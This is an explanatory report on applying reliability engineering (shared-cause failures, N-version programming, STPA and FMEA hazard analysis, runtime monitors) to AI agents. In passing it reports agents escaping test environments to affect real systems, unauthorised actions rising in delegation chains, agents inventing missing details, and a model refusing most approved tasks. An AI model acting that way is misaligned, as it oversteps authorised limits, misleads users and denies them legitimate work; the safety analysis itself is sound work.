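### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers often deal with an unreliable component by adding a second one. If each component fails once in 1,000 demands, and they fail independently, both fail once in a million demands. Real components usually share something, such as a power supply, a maintenance crew or a design, so one fault can disable both. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system triplicated for safety.

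The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for such common-cause failures. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from shared causes that disable every channel, and that the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability *p*, then

P(both fail) = β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this gives

0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

The pair now fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times more often than if the channels failed independently, even though only a tenth of each channel's failures are shared. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from shared causes, so a third channel would barely reduce it. It would be better to find and remove what the channels have in common.

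Engineers estimate β from the records of similar equipment, but operators of AI agents rarely keep such records. For code faults, β is close to 1 among identical copies of a conventional program, because the copies respond to the same input in the same way. Two runs of one language model can differ, and the pass-or-fail version of the "Hot Mess" measure shows by how much. If a test fails in a share *q* of runs, two separate runs both fail it with probability *q*², which equals bias². Across a set of tests, the chance that a second run fails where the first one did is therefore 1 minus the error-incoherence. A second run is likely to avoid scattered errors but repeat consistent ones, which a whole fleet of agents would share.

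### Programs written independently

If identical copies fail together, a natural remedy is to have different people write separate versions of the program and let the versions vote. Engineers call this N-version programming. It was usually justified by the assumption that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

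Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more, which they estimated was equivalent to about twenty years of operation. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But 1,255 tests made more than one program fail, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and two tests made eight programs fail at once.

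Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Some forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which earlier users had already debugged.

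Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion was modest. They said voting might still help, but nobody should calculate its benefit as though failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

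| | Students (Knight and Leveson) | AI agents (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, per million tests | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

The agents wrote a larger number of perfect programs than the students did, but the agents' failures also coincided. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Even when two faulty programs came from different coding tools, they often failed on exactly the same tests (87 of 158 pairs).

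Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst groups still failed on 419 tests because their members shared the same misunderstanding. That was close to the 429 failures of one of the worse single programs.

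*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit on 224 smaller programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.

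### Shared errors among language models

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, which helps only if the second model catches errors that the first one misses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one time in three expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who chooses the two best models may therefore get less variety than one who chooses two weaker ones.

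Models can be even more likely to make the same mistakes in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the correct answer, but voting could not identify which one.

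Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether fixed statements were true. If the models wrongly accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false statement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

For rare failures this is almost the same as the beta-factor model. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 times, with a correlation of 0.1, again fail together about once in 10,000 times. Language models fail far more often than that, so the first term matters too. For this reason, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families brought little benefit, and that the checker's accuracy mattered more. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, mixed pairs had a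 lower error correlation (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose slightly.

Correlations between pairs of models can also hide the worst case, in which every model fails at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. If their errors were fully independent, all three would be wrong together on one question in eight. But with the same pairwise correlations, they could all be wrong together on one question in four, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for such joint failures among 67 models. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 were wrong on 17, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen cases are few, and a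 handful of mistakes in the answer key would change the figure, but the prediction was too low, which is a warning to anyone who relies on a large panel of models as a safeguard.

All of these studies measured answers to test questions or faults in short programs, not accidents, so a company can't use them to set a value of β for its own agents. They do show that different brand names are poor evidence of independence. Pan and colleagues likewise conclude that when agents in a team run on the same model, multiplying their reliabilities gives a misleading estimate of the team's reliability.

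### Cascades and speed

In a cascade, one system's output or collapse causes the next system to fail. For example, a pricing agent misreads a cost, a purchasing agent orders far too much at the wrong price, and a payments agent empties the account. The purchasing and payments agents may both have handled their input correctly.

Whether a cascade dies out depends on how many further failures each failure causes. If the average is *m* and *m* is below 1, one initial failure leads on average to a total of

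1 / (1 − *m*)

failures, counting itself. That is 2 when *m* is 0.5 and 10 when *m* is 0.9. At 1 or above, the cascade can keep growing until it runs out of systems to reach or somebody breaks the connection. A small increase in how tightly systems depend on one another can thus turn a nuisance into a disaster. Pan and colleagues describe a related problem in chains of agents that delegate work to one another. In some of these chains, unauthorised actions became more common as the chain grew longer, even while the agents completed more of their tasks. An operator who tracked only completed work would have wanted longer chains.

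Two of the best-documented examples of fast-growing failures, Knight Capital's losses in 2012 and the CrowdStrike outage in 2024, came from ordinary software rather than AI.

Knight's order router ran on eight servers, and a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of them. Before the market opened on the day of the failure, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the runaway trading began, employees tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers also contained the old function, so incoming orders began to trigger it there too. The employees' mistake about where the problem lay had turned a fault on one server into a common-cause failure of all eight. Over the 45 minutes, Knight lost an average of more than $10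 million a minute.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system and is updated frequently to recognise new attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out an update that made the software look for a twenty-first item in a list of only twenty. The mismatch had been present for months, but earlier updates had not used the missing item. Computers that received the new file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand because the machines couldn't start up to download a correction.

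The computer crashes had a single cause, which reached millions of identical copies at nearly the same time. The wider disruption was a cascade in which airlines lost the computers they used to check in passengers and assign crews, so flights that had nothing wrong with them did not leave. Some airlines needed days to get aircraft and crews back into position after their computers were working again.

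In both cases the harm grew faster than people could respond. Automatic limits such as circuit breakers can stop a failure sooner than a person could, and a staged release reduces the number of machines that fail before anyone notices. CrowdStrike responded in 78 minutes, which was fairly quick but far too slow for an update that had gone to so many machines at once.

Much of this also applies to AI agents. A company can run thousands of copies of one agent, a supplier can change the underlying model for all its customers on the same day, and agents can act much faster than a person can read their logs. But agents vary their behaviour, so a flaw in a model might affect only some of the copies, whereas CrowdStrike's file crashed machines uniformly. This variation would also make the cause harder to find.

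Agents could also make a failure worse while trying to repair it. Hochstein expects some companies to put agents in charge of responding to software outages, and thinks they will often succeed, but fears an incident that is too complex for the agents, which make it worse before any human gets involved. The engineers would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had done since, possibly while the agents were still making changes. This is a forecast, and people can worsen a failure without AI, as Knight's employees did. But they made their mistaken repair by hand, and an agent could attempt many such repairs in the same time.

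## Can the dangerous failures be foreseen before deployment?

Before an airliner carries passengers, engineers perform a hazard analysis, in which they try to list what could go wrong with it and decide which problems need a remedy. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner note in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015) that industry has more than a hundred techniques for this, but analysts regularly use only a few.

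### From the parts up, and from the accident down

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team divides the system into components, writes down what each one is for, and lists the ways it could stop doing that. For each failure mode, the team looks for causes and traces the effect upwards. The effect of a failure at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up, as Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. The team then scores each mode, usually from 1 to 10, for its severity, its likelihood and the difficulty of detecting it. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number", and the team prioritises the modes with the highest numbers.

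Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with one accident, asks what could directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause until the answers are simple events. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

Suppose the accident is that a company permanently loses its customer records. That requires an AI agent to wipe the live data AND the company to have no usable backup. The backup may be missing because the nightly copying has stopped OR because the agent's command removed the backup too. If the agent has a 5 per cent chance of wiping the live data in a given year, and the two backup problems have chances of 10 and 5 per cent when it does, then for independent events

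P(loss) = 0.05 × (0.10 + 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.05) ≈ 0.007

or about one chance in 140 each year. The tree is also useful without any numbers. Analysts search it for "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident. A wipe combined with stopped copying is a cut set of two events. A single command that removes both the data and the backup is a cut set of one, so a design that allows it breaks aviation's rule against catastrophic single failures.

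### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Both techniques look for something that fails, but the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which every component did what its designers had asked. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the device, and the cars were stuck on board until tow trucks arrived. In another case, a Navy pilot on a planned test tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

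Learned systems are especially prone to this kind of accident. An engineer can list the ways a valve might fail because the valve's function is written down, but no one has written down a function for any of a language model's billions of parameters. When a model does harm, the hardware and the code around it may be working exactly as built.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Nancy Leveson, who with Knight had tested the independence of separately written programs, began developing it in 2004. It has four steps:

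1. The analysts name the losses that nobody is willing to accept, the hazards that could lead to them, and a constraint that would prevent each hazard.
2. They draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back. The drawing includes people and organisations as well as machines.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
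4. They look for reasons why a controller might do any of these things, such as a mistaken belief about the situation, and why a correct command might have no effect.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt these steps to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to the user's coworkers, even though every tool worked and there was no attacker. To foresee such cases, Doshi and colleagues list the people the agent affects, ask what each person values, and define a loss for each value. For privacy, the loss is the disclosure of private information. From that loss they derive a requirement for the agent's emails, and from the requirement an exact rule about which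 data may reach the email tool.

Doshi and colleagues then put the rule into a formal model, and a program searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rule but none with it, and the agent could still reschedule meetings with the rule in place. This is a stronger result than a test on sample conversations could give, but it applies only to the model of the agent. In real use, something must correctly label the data as private, and they had yet to build the software that would enforce the rule.

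### The database agent, analysed twice

Suppose a company lets an agent read, change and delete its customer records. The company copies the database every night and keeps each copy for thirty days. An FMEA might contain the following rows, with invented scores on which 10 is worst:

| Component and failure mode | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
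| Backup job stops without warning | No recent copy to restore | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Database connection drops during an update | Some records change and others don't | 5 | 6 | 4 | 120 |
| Language model chooses the wrong table to delete | Live records are missing until someone restores them | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 |
| Report tool writes dates in the wrong format | Staff correct reports by hand | 2 | 9 | 4 | 72 |

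The first row alone could justify the exercise, because the company can guard against this hidden failure with little effort by practising a restore every week. The row for the language model is less satisfactory, because choosing the wrong table is one of countless mistakes the model could make, and examining the model's parts would not give the team a list of the others.

For STPA, the company might name two losses, the permanent loss of customer records and the disclosure of private ones. Two of the commands in its control loops are the agent's command to delete records and an administrator's command to restore them:

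| How the command could be unsafe | Agent deletes records | Administrator restores a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | A customer's private data stays in the database after a valid request to erase it | Nobody restores after a mistaken deletion |
| Given | The agent deletes customers who are still owed refunds | An old copy overwrites valid new orders |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes duplicate records before merging their order histories | The last good copy has already expired |
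| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Deletion continues after an employee withdraws the request | The restore stops halfway and leaves a mixture of old and new records |

Several of these entries can combine to cause an accident even though every component works as designed. Suppose an employee asks the agent to clear out inactive customers. The agent reasonably takes "inactive" to mean having ordered nothing for a year, and deletes everyone who fits, including some people who are owed refunds. The backup job runs correctly every night, but it now copies a database without those customers. After thirty days it discards the last backup that included them, as its designers intended. A team could check each component against its function and never find this sequence. STPA leads the team towards it by having them ask when a restore would come too late and what feedback would alert the administrator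 in time. The company might then have the agent report whom it is about to delete, and keep some backups for longer than customers usually take to complain.

STPA gives no failure rates, and it can't predict which instructions the model will misread. An analyst using STPA would find the dropped database connection only by thinking of it in the fourth step, whereas one using FMEA would find it routinely. STPA also depends on the list of losses. If nobody at the company lists an enormous bill for computing time as a loss, analysts won't look for the commands that could cause one.

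### The trouble with multiplying scores

In the FMEA table, wiping live records and misprinting dates have the same priority number. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains why the method produces such results. The scores are ordinal, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. The product of three such scores therefore does not measure anything.

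The arithmetic has odd effects. Although the numbers run from 1 to 1,000, only 120 different values can occur, and 24 different combinations of scores give 72. An equal change in severity can also have very unequal results:

3 × 8 × 8 = 192, but 4 × 8 × 8 = 256

8 × 3 × 8 = 192, but 9 × 3 × 8 = 216

Raising the severity by one point adds 64 in the first case but only 24 in the second, where the harm was already serious. If each point stood for a tenfold increase, as on a logarithmic scale, the team should add the likelihood and severity scores instead of multiplying them.

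The choice of ranking can change what a hospital fixes first. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. Coaching the breathing of patients who did not need it had a severity of 5 but received the highest priority number, 400. Treating the wrong patient had the maximum severity of 10, but its priority number was only 40 because the team thought it unlikely and easy to detect, so it was not in the top ten. When Gilmore and Rowbottom ranked the failures by severity first, treating the wrong patient came joint third. A company could also rank its agents' possible failures by severity first, and require action on any failure it cannot undo, whatever the other scores.

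### The Boeing 737 MAX

An analysis can also identify a failure but underestimate its severity. In its hazard assessments for the 737 MAX, Boeing considered unintended activation of MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both crashes. It rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it quickly.

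The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA expected, and the board's chairman said they had faced several alarms and alerts at once, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume how pilots would respond, but the NTSB found that it did not clearly explain how to account for multiple alerts.

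The rating mattered because the ban on single failures covers only those with catastrophic effects. Once Boeing had counted on the pilots to keep the effect small, it could let the function depend on one sensor. This failure mode was already on the list, so a longer list would not have helped. The company with the database agent would make the same mistake if it rated a deletion low-severity because "someone will notice and restore the data". It would be safer to rate the deletion as if nobody will intervene, and to ask separately for evidence that somebody will.

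*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to examine such assumptions early. For each point where an AI system and a person exchange information, analysts ask a fixed set of questions, such as whether small changes in the input alter the output, and whether the person will use the output as the designer intended. In the paper's invented example, an AI system recommends a landing order that an air traffic controller can't understand in the time available. The controller may ignore the system or follow it without understanding why. Larwood and colleagues do not regard their questions as exhaustive.

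### Hazard analysis for AI

Pan and colleagues structure an FMEA around the same four levels they use to sort AI failures. Their summary lists typical causes, warning signs and controls for twelve failure modes, but no priority numbers. For example, unsafe actions can result from ambiguous instructions, excessive permissions or having no way to undo a change. An attempt to run a destructive command is a warning sign, and the controls include an independent check before the agent acts.

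The levels are most useful when a team might otherwise stop at the first cause it finds. Pan and colleagues apply them to recent security tests in which agents escaped their test environments and affected real systems. The environment had a way out, which is a component failure, but closing it would leave three other problems: the agent's working loop did not stop when the agent passed the intended boundary, the agent's conduct went beyond what anyone had authorised, and the people running the test did not oversee it well enough.

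*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with an extended version called DeepSTPA, which also covers the development process and the machine-learning functions in finer detail. DeepSTPA found hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it was more complex and took longer.

Language models may reduce the work this analysis takes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they worked effectively through a checklist of unsafe commands, with people then reviewing the results. However, a model that helps to analyse an agent may miss the same hazards as the agent, since language models often make the same mistakes. The software around the model can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind and identifies hazards such as a report being emailed while the tool's own checks still show errors.

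### How much do analysts find?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and that it took much less time and money. Leveson invented STPA, so independent comparisons deserve more weight, and their results are mixed. Teikari (2014), reviewing methods for use in nuclear control systems, reports that in some systems STPA found faults that the traditional methods missed. But Sulaman and colleagues got similar results from FMEA and STPA when they compared them on the same collision-avoidance system for cars.

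Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques to identify safety requirements for software, applying each technique to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft.

| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the requirements reported | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
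| Average share of the types of requirement | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA found the most and took the longest, which contradicts the claim that it takes less effort, at least for beginners. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which usually means the share of everything there is to find. Here it means the share of what the students reported using the three techniques combined, so the three values add up to 1 and the experiment can't show how much all three techniques missed.

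One way to estimate what everybody missed comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches and marks some, releases them, and sees how many of the next catch have marks. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, applied this idea to a London service for patients on a blood-thinning drug. Five staff members spent six hours on a form of FMEA and listed 72 risks. Five others spent two hours on a structured series of "what if" questions and listed 61. If a partial match counts as half, about 23 risks were on both lists, so

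total risks ≈ 72 × 61 / 23 ≈ 190

The two groups together had found about 110 risks, which leaves an estimated 80 that neither had noticed. The estimate assumes that the groups worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. It is too low if some risks are obvious to everyone and others to almost no one, because the groups will then find more of the same risks. It is too high if the groups used methods that directed their attention to different risks, which reduces the overlap.

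The overlap was no better for the worst risks. The FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis, but none had a full match on the other list. Both groups missed hazards that the service already knew about, such as poor communication with family doctors. Their shared map of the work covered only what happened inside the service, and the most serious risks arose when patients entered or left it. One group asked whether patients understood their treatment but set the question aside because it did not fit the procedure.

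Two teams using the same method can differ just as much. Shebl and colleagues studied two hospital teams that had each done an FMEA on the use of the same two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. STPA also depends on the people who carry it out. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) sets out a more formal way to build the scenarios in its final step, partly to reduce that dependence and make gaps easier to find.

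Incident reports provide a more direct test. Of 22 relevant incidents with the antibiotics, the teams had foreseen 13. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. In Gilmore and Rowbottom's radiotherapy study, the analysis had covered 25 of 38 incidents, and most of the others were delays or problems with appointment times. These figures suggest that a careful team foresees perhaps six in ten of the things that later go wrong. But staff reported the incidents voluntarily, and none in the radiotherapy study was worse than a "minor radiation incident", so such a team could foresee a quite different share of catastrophes.

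For AI agents, the nearest thing to such a test is a catalogue of failure modes that Microsoft published in April 2025 and called a first iteration. The company's security testers based it on their own work with Microsoft's agents, input from colleagues in other departments and interviews with outside developers. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven failure modes after another year of testing, which confirmed some of the original predictions, contradicted others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated.

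Not all seven additions correct oversights. One covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, which had moved from research into real products during the year, and another separates out something that the first version had included in a broader category. Still, a well-informed catalogue needed substantial revision within about a year, partly because the technology had changed. All seven additions concern attackers or information that would help them, as one would expect from people whose job is to imitate attackers, so they are weak evidence about whether the catalogue covers accidents like the deletion of the inactive customers.

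An incomplete list of failure modes can be extended as people learn from incidents. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes after studying the incidents, and *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* tests a reporting system that links directly to a hospital's FMEA database. This works for failures that are common and mild enough for people to report and learn from. If a deletion could close the company, the first report would come too late, so the company also has to protect its records against deletions whose cause nobody has thought of.

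## How can a system be designed to fail safely?

No hazard analysis lists every failure, so engineers also prepare for failures that nobody predicted. In failure-aware design, the system detects that something is wrong, falls back on simpler behaviour, stays in a state where it does no further harm, and recovers. Each of these steps can go wrong. In October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco badly injured a pedestrian while carrying out its fallback.

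### Noticing that something is wrong

A wrong answer from a learned model is much harder to detect than a sensor that has stopped sending data, because the model is still running normally. Many models attach a probability to each answer. Developers can treat a low probability as a warning if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers given a probability of 90 per cent are right about 90 per cent of the time. They can also train several versions of a model and treat disagreement among them as a warning, although versions trained on the same data may all give the same wrong answer. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Synergistic Simplex* that such methods can flag unreliable outputs but cannot guarantee safety.

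How sure a system should be before it acts depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose it costs a company $5 to interrupt an employee with a question, and a mistaken deletion by its database agent costs $100,000. The agent should go ahead without asking only if

P(mistake) × $100,000 < $5

which means a chance of error below 1 in 20,000. To find out whether the model's probabilities are accurate at that level, the company would need records of many tens of thousands of similar deletions. It would be simpler to make the agent ask every time.

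Models can also be confidently wrong about inputs unlike anything in their training data. Developers therefore add a detector that measures how far each new input lies from the training data and raises an alarm if the distance is large. Because unfamiliar situations are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 per cent of these but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary situations. The share of alarms that are real is

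(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009

or fewer than one in a hundred. A car that made an emergency stop at every alarm would be unusable and probably dangerous to the traffic behind it. Its designers can raise the alarm threshold and miss more of the real cases, or they can choose a milder response, such as slowing down.

With an agent, the missing piece is often a fact or a permission, and the model's confidence reveals little about either. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose that agents should practise "informed abstention", in which the agent holds back its next action, names what is missing and takes a definite step to obtain it. They describe three situations that call for it:

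- A required detail is missing, as when a user asks for a bonus for Sarah without saying which Sarah or how much. The agent should ask for that detail.
- The agent cannot confirm something it relies on, such as whether its last command worked. It should make one limited check and pass the matter to a person if the result is unclear.
- The action would create a commitment or a major change that nobody has explicitly approved. The agent should describe exactly what it is about to do and wait for approval.

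Developers have had little reason to build agents that do this, because most tests reward finishing the task. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite graders of web agents that give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. They also cite a test of 144 cases in which the safest agent failed 23.9 per cent of the time, partly by inventing missing details instead of asking for them.

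In the paper's own experiment, seven models used simulated tools for personnel records and computer infrastructure. In 120 hazardous scenarios, a detail, a confirmation or an approval was missing, so the agent should have paused. In the other 24, which were authorised tasks, the user had supplied everything, so the agent should have gone ahead. Each model ran with no policy on pausing, with a policy written into its instructions, and with a separate program that checked each action before the tool carried it out. The program looked for missing details, checked the current state of the system, and used a second language model to judge whether the user had given approval. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of hazardous scenarios in which the agent paused or the program stopped it, and the second is the percentage of authorised tasks that the agent completed.

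| Model | No policy | Policy in the instructions | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |

Without a policy, none of the models was good at stopping at the right times. Llama went ahead in nearly half of the hazardous cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused most tasks the user had already approved. Written instructions made GPT-4o much safer, but it completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks. The separate check gave every model its best safety score, and every model except Llama its best usability score.

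With only 24 authorised tasks, a single task changes the usability score by about four points. A language model generated the 144 scenarios from 24 that people had written, so they provide less evidence than 144 independent scenarios would. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think the safety scores level off near 90 per cent because some agents declined in words without calling a tool, so the check never ran. If so, some of the apparent misses were harmless. But a check that might miss several hazardous actions in a hundred can't be the only protection against irreversible ones.

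### A simple controller in reserve

Once a system has detected a problem, it needs a fallback. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a complex controller does the normal work and a much simpler one, which engineers have checked thoroughly, serves as a backup. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches to the backup before the complex controller can break a safety limit. Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes as a filter on the main controller's commands.

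Because the monitor does not depend on how the main controller works, developers can replace a neural network with a larger one without proving again that the monitor and the reserve keep the system safe. This is very useful for AI, since test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller could prevent a crash. The monitor must therefore keep the car within the smaller set of states from which the simple controller can still stop it in time.

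Suppose a driverless car is moving at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d*. It takes time *t* for the monitor to detect the danger and for the brakes to act, and the brakes then slow the car at a rate *a*. The car can stop in time only if

*d* > *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the right-hand side is

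20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 43 metres

The monitor must therefore take over while the obstacle is still more than 43 metres away. At half the speed, 13 metres would be enough. The delay must include the time between checks, and the threshold should allow for the main controller giving faulty commands until the last moment. If the car could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during the half-second delay, the threshold would rise to about 49 metres.

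The 43-metre threshold is safe only if the assumptions behind it hold. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, a car whose monitor switches at 43 metres will hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, or 32 miles per hour. A cautious designer could use the wet-road figure at all times, which gives a threshold of 77 metres, but the monitor would then often interrupt a car that was driving safely on a dry road.

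The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose reserve system uses a simple geometric method to find obstacles in laser measurements. The method provably detects any obstacle above a certain height, and that height increases with distance. This sets a maximum safe speed. If the method is certain to detect a particular obstacle only within 30 metres, the equation above limits the car to about 16 metres per second, or 36 miles per hour.

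Few monitors for driverless cars can rely entirely on such simple methods. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that it is hard to build a monitor for such a car without using AI to perceive its surroundings. They suggest that a monitor which uses AI should have a simpler monitor of its own, and so on until engineers can check the last one by conventional means. Perception Simplex is close to that last level, but it covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is or where it will go next.

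Its only response is also a full stop, which makes the car frustrating to use. In the newer design by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer reports to the main controller which limit its plan would break and requests another plan. It brakes only if the second plan also fails the check. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always satisfies the safety limits if the check never approves an unsafe action, the car starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and conditions stay within those assumed in the design.

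Some fallbacks are too complex to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

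A similar boundary could protect the company's customer records. Before each deletion, a monitor could check that there is a recent, tested backup that the agent cannot access, and block the command if there isn't one.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

The most impressive record for runtime assurance comes from fighter aircraft, where the main controller is a human pilot. In late 2014 the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

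In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

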